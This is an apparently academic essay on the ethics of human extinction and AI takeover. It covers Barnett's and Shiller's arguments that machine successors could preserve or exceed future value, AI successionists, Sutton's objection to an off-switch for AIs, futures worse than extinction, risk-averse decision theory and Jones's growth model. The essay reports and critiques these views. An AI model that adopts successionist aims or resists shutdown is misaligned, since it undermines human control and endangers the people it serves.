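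Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, distinguishes terminal extinction, in which our species dies out, from final extinction, in which it dies out without leaving any successors. An asteroid that wiped out humanity would cause final extinction, but an AI takeover might not.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to mean our species and any descendants with at least comparable moral status, even non-biological ones (quoted in Torres 2025, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*). On that definition, such machines could replace all of us without causing human extinction. Torres objects that two people can then agree on avoiding human extinction while one wants to preserve our species and the other wants to replace it.

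### Barnett's argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that the survival of machines undermines the usual total-view case for delaying superintelligence. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual case for delay is that a catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would only postpone it slightly.
2. An asteroid that ended all complex life would destroy that value. After an AI takeover, machines could continue civilisation and spread through space.
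3. Impartial value doesn't depend on a mind's species or on what the mind is made of.
4. We have no good evidence that a machine civilisation would contain much less value than a human one.
5. The clearest loss from a takeover is therefore the loss to the people alive when it happens.
6. Delay also harms people now alive, because some will die before AI produces the medicines that could have saved them.

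Therefore, the total view supports delay only with a further premise, such as that the machines' future would be worse than ours or that the human species matters for its own sake.

Barnett suspects that most people who want a delay rely on the species premise without saying so, and he considers it a bias. He accepts that someone could build a consistent utilitarian case on the other premise. He also insists that human extinction would be a devastating tragedy for the people who died. He denies only that it would be astronomically bad, because it would not necessarily end all future value.

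Barnett compares an AI takeover to the ordinary replacement of one generation by the next, in which everyone alive also dies and newcomers inherit the world. The comparison leaves out the killing, which matters on his own view because he cares about the victims.

### Would the machines' future be any good?

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. Bostrom imagined a technologically advanced society that builds complex structures but contains no conscious beings and nobody whose welfare matters. If a takeover led to such a society, the outcome would be no better than the asteroid on the total view. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks public arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, records two speakers who argue that the end of consciousness would be the end of all value.

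Barnett replies that people who make the usual case for delay seldom argue that AI will lack consciousness. Many of them accept functionalism, the theory that consciousness depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of. He also expects commercial pressure to produce AIs with complex preferences, which he thinks are enough to make them matter morally. People who fear a takeover already assume that AIs will have goals, so he thinks they can't easily deny this.

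People who fear a machine takeover can deny that the machines' goals matter morally. A chess program tries to win, but few people think that losing is bad for it. If a much more capable system with goals of this kind could seize control of the world, we could fear it without being committed to valuing its future.

Other critics say AIs probably won't care about the things that make a future good. Successive human generations share genes and much of their culture, so they have far more values in common than humans and machines probably will. Barnett answers that future AIs won't be random minds, since people will train them on human data. He also asks whose values count as human values, given how much people disagree.

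That may be a fair defence of AIs in general, but the fourth premise has to hold for an AI that has killed everyone. The killing would be evidence that the training had failed and that the system placed little value on other minds.

Yudkowsky's position shows that this worry need not come from attachment to our species. In a remark that Torres quotes, he says he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable one, to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun. He opposes building superintelligence now because he expects the one that kills us to want no happy minds around, and not to be happy itself. That is a further premise of the kind Barnett asks for, although Barnett can reasonably ask for evidence that it's true. (If the machines suffered on a vast scale instead, a takeover could be worse than an empty universe.)

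Barnett considers our ignorance symmetrical, since a machine civilisation could turn out far better or far worse than a human one, so he recommends suspending judgment. But two futures can be equally likely to be the better one and still differ in expected value. Suppose the human future is worth 100. If the machine future has an even chance of being worth 0 or 110, its expected value is 55. If the even chance is between 0 and 1,000, its expected value is 500. To compare the two futures, we would have to estimate how much better or worse the machine future might be, and nobody has a reliable way to do that.

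### The break-even risk with successors

The expected-value argument assumed that extinction has the same value on both paths. That assumption now fails, because a pandemic on the cautious path would leave no machine civilisation behind, while a takeover on the risky path might. Let human survival on the cautious path be worth 1, success on the risky path 1 + g, a takeover that kills everyone k, and extinction without successors 0. The risky path is then better when

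p < (q + g)/(1 + g − k).

The table gives the break-even risk for three values of k. These percentages are purely illustrative.

| Value of a takeover, relative to human survival (k) | Success improves the future by 1%, no background risk | Success brings no improvement, 3% background risk without successors | Success starts a billion-year future ten years sooner, no background risk |
|---|---|---|---|
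| 0% | 1% | 3% | 1 in 100 million |
| 50% | 2% | 6% | 1 in 50 million |
| 90% | 9% | 30% | 1 in 10 million |

If a takeover would preserve 90 percent of the value of human survival, the acceptable risk is about ten times as high as if it would preserve none. This matters a lot when humanity faces a serious background risk. But it barely strengthens the case for haste when the only benefit is an earlier start, because losing the remaining 10 percent would still be an astronomical loss.

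Barnett's own example shows how strong his fourth premise has to be. He imagines a ten-year pause that lowers the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2 percent to 1 percent. About 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, so if AI could have saved them all, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save, in expectation, about 82 million people now alive. If we ignore future lives, the pause loses about 600 million more lives than it saves.

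If we also count the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's most cautious estimate, and the machines' future would be worth 90 percent as much as ours, the pause also saves the equivalent of ten trillion lives. For the 600 million to decide the result, the machines' future would have to be worth at least 99.9994 percent as much as ours. If it were worth 110 percent, the takeover would be better on the total view, despite the eight billion deaths.

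On the total view, the interests of people now alive decide the matter only if the two futures are almost exactly equal in expected value. Someone who follows Barnett's advice to suspend judgment might still let those interests decide. But that means setting aside the largest stakes because they are too hard to estimate, which the total view doesn't tell us to do.

One critic also disputed the example's inputs. He had offered 2 percent as a deliberately low estimate of the risk, and he expected a pause to lower the risk by more than one percentage point a year. If so, the pause would be justified even without counting future lives, because only about 0.8 percent of the world's population dies each year.

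The result is stranger if the cautious path means never building superintelligence. In the earlier example, success would lead to a million times as many lives as staying on Earth. If a takeover were worth half as much as success, it would be worth 500,000 times as much as safe survival on Earth. The break-even risk would exceed 100 percent, so on the total view, certain human extinction by takeover would be better than the cautious path. Many people will see this as a reason to doubt the total view.

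### Is it a bias to prefer our own species?

Several of Barnett's critics openly accept the species premise. One says he values the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that killed everyone. Another points out that most people want humanity to continue and have no comparable wish for AI descendants.

Barnett doubts that this preference is strong, because people spend most of their income on themselves and their families and save little for distant generations. But as a critic replied, this is weak evidence because one household's savings do almost nothing for humanity's survival. People might choose very differently if they could vote on it.

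He also imagines two scenarios. In one, everyone alive gets another 100 years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, after which sentient aliens settle the Earth. In the other, everyone has two hellish years and a painful death, and new humans replace them. He expects most people to choose the first. They probably would, but this shows only that there are some sacrifices they wouldn't make to preserve the species. A better test would keep the lives and deaths of present people the same and change only who comes afterwards.

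Some reasons to care about humanity are more principled than membership of the same species. Frick bases humanity's final value on capacities that machines might also have, so his view may give little reason to prefer humans to sufficiently similar successors. Cohen's conservatism gives a stronger reason to prefer humans, because they already exist and the successors don't.

Successors might also make extinction less bad for people whose projects depend on later generations. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that such beings could make our lives more meaningful, partly by providing the kind of collective afterlife that Scheffler thinks we need. Successors would serve this purpose best if they cared about what we had started, and an AI that killed us is unlikely to continue projects such as cancer research.

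### Shiller's case for choosing replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), goes further than Barnett and argues that we should let machines replace us. He assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait, including consciousness and the capacity for love, and without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires.

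Shiller's main principle is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we would sacrifice comparatively little, even if this changes who will exist. Most people already accept that we shouldn't enrich ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain, and Shiller finds no good way to accept that and reject his principle. The view that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them may not justify treating the two cases differently, because a choice that makes the future worse can also change who exists, and so need not lower any particular person's well-being (the non-identity problem).

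He argues that human lives are far from the best possible, and that artificial beings could use the same land, energy and materials to live much better ones. He concludes that once we can make such beings, we should bring about our own extinction to make room for them. A wide person-affecting view might support much the same conclusion, since it requires us to create the happier of two possible people.

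Shiller rules out force and suicide, and he wouldn't stop anyone from having children. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says this would be the good and decent thing to do, but he doesn't say whether we have an obligation to do it.

One objection is that we could improve human beings instead. Shiller replies that designing new minds will probably be easier than repairing ours, and that improved humans would still need food and space. A second objection is that humans add to the world's diversity. He answers that artificial beings could be far more varied, and that we could keep a few small communities of humans anyway. This concession weakens his thesis considerably, because the argument then supports giving most resources to machines but doesn't require humans to go extinct.

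He suggests three places where sceptics might disagree. They could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have done so, find something in us that machines can't replace, or hold that we owe little to future generations. He thinks it is very reasonable to doubt that we could know we had created artificial minds, but that this doubt doesn't affect the moral question.

Even if Shiller is right, his argument gives little support to a dangerous race to build superintelligence. His argument depends on us choosing what our successors will be like, and in a takeover we would lose that choice. If more time would help us create beings with good lives, someone who accepts his argument has a reason to wait.

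### Recent support and opposition

People who want AI to inherit the world are now often called AI successionists. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), they think it would be wrong to hold AIs back, or even to align them with human values, if the machines could become our moral superiors. Some of them met at a symposium in New York in September 2025. Vox reports that one guest, the former congressman Brad Carson, dissented and said he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him that most people in the room disagreed with him, and that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would.

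Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, likens AIs to children. In a Wall Street Journal essay excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked about AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". But most parents would restrain a child who was about to kill someone, for reasons unrelated to DNA. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) that people with views like Sutton's were "playing dice with humanity's future".

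In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers, including the AI critic Gary Marcus, thought Musk was endorsing the replacement of humanity. But Musk didn't say in the post what should happen to humans afterwards.

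In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres warns that the label leaves out people who want to become posthuman themselves, for instance by uploading their minds to computers. Some of them hope that ordinary humans will live alongside posthumans. Torres finds such coexistence totally implausible, arguing that humans would be useless to posthumans and would take up resources.

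Whether posthumans would let humans survive depends on what the posthumans value. A civilisation spread across the Virgo Supercluster would give up only about one star in ten trillion by leaving humans the Sun. If it strictly maximised total well-being, it might still take the Sun, since by Bostrom's figures each star could support 10²⁵ simulated people. If it cared about existing people for their own sake, it could easily spare the Sun.

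Humans could also survive but lose control of their future. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a conversation with someone building AI at a large company who expects superintelligence to disempower humanity permanently. He doesn't want this, but considers it much better than everyone dying. In late November 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly rejected handing control to AI, though Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's earlier writing suggests otherwise. Permanent disempowerment could be an existential catastrophe even if humans don't go extinct.

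## Futures that could be worse than extinction

Humanity could lose control of its future and still be better off than if it died out. If a superintelligence took charge of the world but left people healthy and mostly happy, humanity would lose most of its potential, yet almost everyone would prefer this to death. A future is worse than extinction only if it contains something so bad that an empty world would be better. If one such future is possible, the claim that nothing is worse than extinction is false, and someone who gambles to avoid extinction could end up with something worse.

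### What such a future might contain

Permanent totalitarian rule is one future that could be worse than extinction. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, imagines ten billion people at a time living in misery for a billion years, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. Past tyrannies ended when rulers died, foreign armies invaded or subjects rebelled. A world government with constant surveillance and loyal machine soldiers might face little threat from any of these. Still, many people have had good lives under dictators. A permanent dictatorship is worse than extinction only if it makes most lives very bad, or if a comfortable life without freedom isn't worth having.

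Suffering among beings that people hardly notice could also make a future worse than extinction. Mogensen notes that American farms produced nearly nine billion chickens for meat in 2007, more than the number of people on Earth. Some writers think these birds have the worst lives of any farm animal. The agricultural economists Bailey Norwood and Jayson Lusk disagree, pointing out that the birds have plenty of food and water and that only about 5 percent die before slaughter. If the pessimists are right and the future contains far more farming, total well-being could be negative even if every human is happy.

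Human survival also affects wild animals. Over about forty years, the number of land vertebrates has fallen by an average of 28 percent. This decline may be an enormous loss if the missing animals would have had good lives, and a gain if hunger, disease and predators would have made most of their lives bad. On the critical-level view, it could be a gain even if their lives would have been mildly good. Digital minds make the possible gains and losses larger still, because companies could copy them cheaply and their experiences might be more intense than ours. If nobody can tell whether such a mind suffers, billions of copies could be in pain without anyone intending it.

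A third possibility is a long human future in which bad lives outnumber good ones. On the total view, whether this is worse than extinction depends on how good or bad the lives are, as well as on how many there are of each. If four billion people have a well-being of 50 and six billion have −10, the total is positive even though most lives are bad. The total can also be negative when most lives are good, for example if nine billion people have a well-being of 5 and one billion have −100.

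### Hook and Russell on nuclear war

The philosophers Sidney Hook and Bertrand Russell had much the same dispute in 1958, about nuclear war and Soviet rule. Russell had said that if the Soviet Union refused every reasonable disarmament agreement, the West should disarm alone, even if that led to Communist domination of the world. He thought a nuclear war might end humanity. Hook replied with "Foreign Policy for Survival" in the *New Leader* on April 7, arguing that the West should keep its weapons and accept some risk of war. The argument continued in July, when the magazine published Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats" (Russell Archives, 2004).

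Russell's case depended partly on tyranny being temporary. He pointed out that Genghis Khan's grandson Kublai was a civilized ruler, and he expected Communist rule to soften too, whereas extinction is permanent. Hook (1962) thought this was too optimistic. He argued in *Partisan Review* that a Communist government with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered a resistance movement. People who had surrendered to avoid nuclear war would then have the same reason to hand over the resistance fighters.

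Someone can be willing to risk extinction to avoid Soviet rule, as Hook was, and still think extinction is the worst outcome. Suppose freedom is worth 100, Soviet rule 80 and extinction 0. Keeping the weapons is then better than surrender as long as the risk of extinction is below 20 percent.

In the 1962 article, Hook also called it "patently absurd" to think that the only alternatives were nuclear war and surrender. The balance of terror was a third possibility, and it might last until both sides agreed to disarm under inspection. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without a nuclear war, which fits Hook's hope for deterrence and Russell's belief that tyrannies end. But one good outcome doesn't show that the risk of war was small, and a Soviet government without foreign rivals might have lasted much longer.

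### Negative utilitarianism and world destruction

Some ethical theories rank extinction above nearly every future. Karl Popper wrote that pleasure can't outweigh pain, and that we should aim for as little avoidable suffering as possible. Philosophers turned this into negative utilitarianism, on which an outcome is worse than another if it contains more total suffering, however much happiness comes with it. (Popper later rejected this interpretation of his remarks.)

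The philosopher R. N. Smart objected to negative utilitarianism in 1958 by imagining a weapon that could instantly and painlessly kill every human being. Everyone who goes on living will suffer at least a little, so the theory seems to imply that using the weapon would be better than not using it.

Simon Knutsson replies that the argument leaves out animals. A weapon that kills only humans ends human suffering, but total suffering could still go up if wild animals then multiply. Mogensen suggests that Smart should have imagined the end of every creature whose life can go well or badly. Knutsson also replies that rival theories face similar objections. On the total view, for example, it would be right to painlessly kill everyone if the killer could replace them with slightly happier beings. This is a fair point against utilitarians who use Smart's argument to defend their own theory, but it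 doesn't make negative utilitarianism easier to accept.

Few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously, though Mogensen finds something compelling in the idea that suffering calls for a response that a lack of pleasure does not. The theory gives less support to a reckless path to superintelligence than it might seem, since a machine civilization that replaced us could contain more suffering than ours does.

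### Benatar's asymmetry

Benatar reaches a similar conclusion from a claim about individual lives. He holds that avoiding pain is good even if the person who would have felt it never exists, while missing out on pleasure is bad only for someone who exists. So coming into existence has a disadvantage, the pain, but no advantage over never existing. Since every life contains some pain, he concludes that it's always better never to be born, and that it would be better if there were no more people.

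Mogensen argues that the conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant the asymmetry. He considers a person, Csaba, whose possible lives have two periods:

| Csaba's life | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mildly pleasant throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Very happy, then slightly painful | 5 | −1 |

Benatar says a life with mild pleasure and no pain is neither a harm nor a benefit, so the second life is no worse for Csaba than never existing. The third life seems better than the second, because the extra happiness in the first period easily outweighs the slight pain in the later one. The third life therefore can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain.

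Benatar mistakenly assumes that something bad and something neutral must add up to something bad. Defenders of the procreation asymmetry have reasons to reject that assumption, as the population examples showed. Benatar could keep his conclusion by denying that pain at one time is ever worth accepting for greater happiness at another. That would be very hard to believe, because it implies that visiting a dentist for the sake of future pleasures is irrational.

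### Suffering that nothing can outweigh

A more moderate view allows happiness to outweigh ordinary pain but not the most extreme suffering. Many people say they would refuse a week of the worst possible torture even if millions of years of bliss followed. They may be unable to imagine either that much happiness or such severe torture, so it's unclear which they underestimate more.

Another reason for the view is a variant of the repugnant conclusion that Arrhenius called the very repugnant conclusion. On the total view, a world where everyone flourishes can be worse than a world with billions of people in agony, if the second world also has enough people whose lives are barely worth living. We can avoid this conclusion by holding that no number of slight pleasures makes up for agony.

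The view has two serious problems. First, if we make the torture very slightly milder, again and again, it eventually becomes an ordinary pain that happiness can outweigh, so there must be a sharp boundary somewhere in between. Second, almost any long human future will include somebody who suffers terribly. If nothing can outweigh that person's suffering, extinction is better than nearly every future we could realistically hope for, unless survival would prevent comparable suffering elsewhere.

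Absolute priority can also favour survival. Mogensen describes a version of the total view that gives higher goods, such as autonomy and scientific understanding, absolute priority over simpler pleasures and pains. On this view, the best human lives are worth having even if they come with any number of lives just bad enough not to be worth living. If farmed chickens have such lives, no number of them could make human survival worse than extinction. But in its simplest form, the view also implies that no amount of purely physical agony could outweigh even a small gain in higher goods.

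Someone who isn't sure which theory is right might average the theories, weighted by their confidence in each. Mogensen thinks this makes the future look somewhat worse. For example, a person evenly divided between the total view and a critical level of 10 will act roughly as if the critical level were 5. Few philosophers defend a negative critical level, which could lower the average.

### Adding a third branch to the calculation

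Let d be the probability that the risky path leads to a future worse than extinction, and let D be the value of that future. Keep extinction at 0 and suppose for now that such a future can't happen on the cautious path. The expected value of the risky path is then dD + (1 − p − d)G, and the risky path is better when

p < 1 − d − ((1 − q)S − dD)/G.

With Bostrom's values of 40 for the cautious path and 1,400 for success, no background risk and no bad future, the break-even risk was about 97 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a future worth −20,000, it falls to

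1 − 0.05 − (40 + 1,000)/1,400 = 20.7 percent.

A value of −20,000 means a future as bad for each person now alive as 20,000 years of ordinary life would be good. For instance, they might live for 1,400 years, each about 14 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. The table shows how the break-even risk changes with the probability and value of the bad future.

| Value of the bad future (D) | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% |
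|---|---|---|---|
| −1,400 | 96.9% | 95.1% | 87.1% |
| −20,000 | 95.6% | 81.9% | 20.7% |
| −100,000 | 89.9% | 24.7% | No risk is acceptable |

When D is −20,000, each additional percentage point of d lowers the break-even risk by about 15 percentage points, because the bad future is 21,400 worse than success, while extinction is only 1,400 worse. If d is above about 6.4 percent, the risky path isn't worth taking even if it carries no risk of extinction.

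The third branch also undermines the argument that any chance is worth taking if extinction is otherwise certain. Suppose everyone will die immediately on the cautious path, so its value is 0. If the risky path has a 50 percent chance of extinction, a 5 percent chance of the bad future and a 45 percent chance of success, its expected value is −1,000 + 630 = −370, which is worse than certain extinction. With d at 5 percent, the risky path is worth taking only if its extinction risk is below about 24 percent.

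But the cautious path can lead to terrible futures too. If it also has a 5 percent chance of the same bad future, the break-even risk goes back up to about 92 percent. If it has a 10 percent chance, its expected value is −1,964, which is worse than certain extinction. Humanity should then take the risky path no matter how likely extinction is, because the risky path has half the chance of the bad future. Someone worried about permanent dictatorship therefore has to ask whether superintelligence makes it more or less likely.

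### Is the future good in expectation?

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that preventing extinction has positive expected value. They expect our descendants to have values that we would mostly approve of on reflection, and the technology to act on them. Our descendants might also relieve suffering that already exists in nature. If humanity died out, some other civilization might settle the same part of space and do worse. Work to prevent extinction also often helps prevent other disasters, because it encourages countries to cooperate.

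In his critique, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that humanity's future matters enormously but doubts it's clearly good. He gives much more weight to extreme suffering, and thinks people could cause a great deal of it while pursuing aims they consider good. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce animal suffering would have been badly wrong, because industrial farming was about to expand. Artificial minds may get even less sympathy than animals. DiGiovanni also thinks that a very good future may, unlike a very bad one, need many different things to go right.

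Suffering can be a by-product of other aims, as it is on chicken farms, where farmers don't want their chickens to suffer. The number of people who want suffering is therefore weak evidence of how much there will be. This weakens the argument that the best futures should be far more likely than equally extreme bad ones because many people want to create happiness and hardly anyone wants to create misery for its own sake. If the best futures were 100 times as likely, survival would be good in expectation unless we counted suffering more than 100 times as heavily as happiness. But nobody has good evidence that they are 100 times as likely.

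The answer could also change over time. Handfield expects impartial reasons to favour ending our species eventually, even if they favour prolonging it now. The last generations would then face a conflict between those reasons and their own projects and attachments.

DiGiovanni opposes trying to cause extinction because attempts would discredit the effort to reduce suffering and betray people with other values, and could cause disasters that leave survivors in a worse world. He recommends working to improve the future instead. William MacAskill's 2025 essay series *Better Futures* reaches a similar practical conclusion, although MacAskill is more hopeful about what humanity could achieve.

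Improving the future might matter more than making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and a surviving civilization will achieve on average 10 percent of the best possible value. The expected value is then 8 percent of the maximum. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.1 percentage points, while raising the average achievement by one percentage point adds 0.8. Improving the future could be much harder, though, and a civilization has to survive before it can benefit. Still, people who disagree about extinction can agree on improving the future, because a better future is preferable whether the one we now expect is good or bad.

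### Does risk aversion favour extinction?

Even if the future is good in expectation, a cautious person might not want to gamble on it. Buchak's rule, risk-weighted expected utility, also covers gambles with more than two outcomes. We start with the value of the worst outcome, then add each step up in value multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of doing at least that well and r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(x) = x, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person might again use r(x) = x².

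Suppose survival has a 70 percent chance of leading to a utopia worth 100 and a 30 percent chance of leading to a dystopia worth −100. Its expected value is 40, well above extinction at 0. With r(x) = x², its risk-weighted value is

−100 + 200 × 0.7² = −2,

so extinction is slightly better.

Risk aversion also has a large effect on the three-branch calculation. When the risky path could end only in success or extinction, squaring lowered the break-even risk of extinction from 97 to about 83 percent. If there is also a 5 percent chance of a future worth −20,000, squaring makes the risky path unacceptable even with no chance of extinction.

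Pettigrew uses Buchak's theory to challenge people who accept the total view and want to prevent extinction. His model has four possible futures, and he measures value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column shows the weight that a moderately risk-averse person, with r(x) = x^1.5, gives each future. This person would find a 50 percent chance of 100 units about as good as 35 units for certain.

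| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 7 million |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the risk-averse person gives it only about a fifth as much weight. Pettigrew considers a donation that would lower the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which in expectation is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. For the risk-averse person, the donation would make things worse, and one that raised the probability of extinction by the same amount would make them better. Mogensen finds that extinction is preferable to survival in this model whenever the exponent in r is above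 about 1.38.

Pettigrew shows that his result holds for a wide range of extinction probabilities. The result depends much more on the happy future being so unlikely, because raising a tiny probability to a power makes it far smaller. If the happy future had a 10 percent chance and the miserable one 0.1 percent, their ratio would be the same, but even someone who squared the probabilities would prefer survival.

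Pettigrew also argues that people who aren't risk-averse should choose as if they were. He imagines the leader of eight climbers who are roped together below a dangerous section. She can't consult the others, but knows that three of them would rather turn back than risk serious injury. He thinks she should turn back, because we should give extra weight to cautious people when our choices could harm them. Many people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, so perhaps everyone should be risk-averse when making choices about humanity's future. He expects many readers to treat this conclusion as a reason to reject the total view or the ethical theory that goes with it, and says he doesn't know which lesson to draw.

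### Replies to Pettigrew

In 2024, *The Monist* published Pettigrew's paper alongside a reply by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*. They expect many people to share Pettigrew's intuition that the lead climber should turn back. They think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent would explain this intuition more naturally than Pettigrew's principle does, though they don't claim that such a duty exists. This explanation also handles a case that is awkward for Pettigrew. A doctor may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the doctor doesn't know how the patient feels about risk in general.

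Taking account of future people's attitudes to risk is even harder, because our choices affect who those people will be. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or very unhappy life, and would grow up to be risk-averse. A different child born later would certainly have a satisfactory life, but would grow up to love risk. The first child's attitude would favour waiting and the second child's would favour the gamble, so whichever child the parent has, the rule implies that the parent chose wrongly.

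In *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen also objects to using a risk-averse rule out of respect for future generations. One difficulty is that we can't calculate how good a gamble is for a person who won't exist in some of its outcomes. We could apply the rule to everyone's total well-being instead, but that can favour a policy that every affected person would reject for themselves. It's then hard to see how the rule respects their risk attitudes.

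Someone could still simply be risk-averse. Mogensen replies that extinction is a gamble too. Another technological species or a machine civilization might take our place, and its values would be harder to predict than ours. We are also uncertain how much happiness and suffering the rest of the universe contains, which matters because Buchak's theory applies to the total value of each outcome.

That uncertainty can reverse a choice. Suppose we can have 2 units of well-being for certain or an equal chance of 1 or 4. Someone who squares the probabilities values the gamble at 1.75 and takes the 2 units. Now suppose the rest of the universe contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20, 60 and 20 percent. Taking the 2 units now also involves risk, since the total could be 2, 7 or 12. Its risk-weighted value is 5.4, compared with 5.57 for the gamble, so the same person now gambles.

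Mogensen does the same for Pettigrew's model. He supposes a 20 percent chance of vast happiness elsewhere, a 20 percent chance of equally vast suffering and a 60 percent chance of nothing. Survival is then better even for extremely risk-averse people, with exponents as high as 21. He admits these probabilities are crude. It's also odd that our reasons for saving humanity should depend so heavily on distant aliens we can't affect.

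Kowalczyk and Venkatesh find another odd implication of Buchak's theory. Suppose our planet and a neighbouring one each face the earlier gamble between utopia and dystopia, and that both will turn out the same way. We can go extinct now, or wait and have a 50 percent chance of developing the technology to end civilization on both planets. If the gamble is unacceptable, waiting should seem better, because it may let us prevent the gamble on both planets. But with squared probabilities, extinction now is worth −2 and waiting is worth −15.5, because the chance of a middling result takes more weight from the best outcome than from the worst one.

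Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical objection is that someone who fears a long miserable future could work to prevent it directly, for example by guarding against permanent dictatorship or ending factory farming. Moving probability from a miserable future to a happy one is better than moving the same amount to extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. Voluntary extinction is very unlikely, since it would require everyone to stop having children. The other routes to extinction they consider are catastrophic climate change, war with more powerful weapons, and a faster race to advanced AI. Each could leave survivors in a worse world, and an AI that disempowered humanity without killing everyone might create the future a risk-averse person most wants to avoid.

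## How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

The break-even formula needs numbers for extinction, success and survival on the cautious path. Economists can estimate similar numbers from how much money people want to accept a small risk of death. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, uses such an estimate to ask how much extinction risk faster growth would justify. He published his model first as a working paper, Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, and then in revised form in an economics journal, Jones (2024), *The AI Dilemma*.

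### When to switch the AI off

In the simplest version of Jones's model, a planner acting for everyone decides how many years, T, to run an advanced AI. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and humanity faces an annual extinction risk δ. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the math simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. The survivors then consume c every year forever.

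Let u(c) be the utility that one person gets from a year of life at consumption c. The planner maximises

e^(−δT) × N × u(c)/ρ,

where N is the population and ρ is the discount rate, the rate at which well-being counts for less the later it comes. N and ρ multiply the gains and the losses equally, so neither affects the best choice of T.

Running the AI for one more year raises consumption by a fraction g. This adds g × c × u′(c) to each person's annual utility, where u′(c) is the utility of an extra dollar. It also costs δ × u(c), the chance of extinction multiplied by everything a year of life is worth. The planner should therefore continue as long as

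u(c) / (u′(c) × c) < g/δ.

The left-hand side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Dividing the utility of a year of life by the utility of a dollar gives the value of that year in dollars, and dividing again by c converts it to years of consumption. The planner should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. With 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk, that happens when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

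### How much living is worth compared with being dead

Jones estimates v for people today from the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 to do a job with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing them, they receive $10 million in total and on average one of them dies, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. American regulators use roughly this figure. Jones divides it by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left, which gives $250,000 per year of life. He puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption.

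AI is worth running only if the annual growth it brings, g, is more than six times the annual risk of extinction, δ. If that risk is 1 percent, for example, AI has to bring more than 6 percent annual growth.

How long to run it depends on how fast v rises as people get richer. Jones uses a standard family of utility functions with constant relative risk aversion (CRRA), which means that people feel the same about gambling a tenth of their consumption whether they are rich or poor:

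u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

γ is the curvature, which also appeared in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's growth model. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, a quarter as much if γ is 2, and an eighth as much if γ is 3.

The constant ū matters a lot here because Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so ū determines how far above zero the utility of being alive is. In most economic problems it makes no difference, because it adds the same amount to every option. If we measure consumption in units of today's American average and γ is 2, then v(c) = ūc − 1. Today c is 1, so for v to equal 6, ū must be 7. A year of life at today's consumption then has a utility of 7 − 1 = 6.

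The calibration fits average Americans but gives strange results for the poor. With γ at 2, utility falls to zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Billions of people live on less than that, and the formula implies that they would be better off dead. We shouldn't put much trust in it when deciding how much risk to impose on them.

### A third for logarithmic utility, a twenty-fifth for curvature 2

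These are the working paper's results for 10 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk:

| Curvature (γ) | Years of running AI | Final consumption compared with today | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

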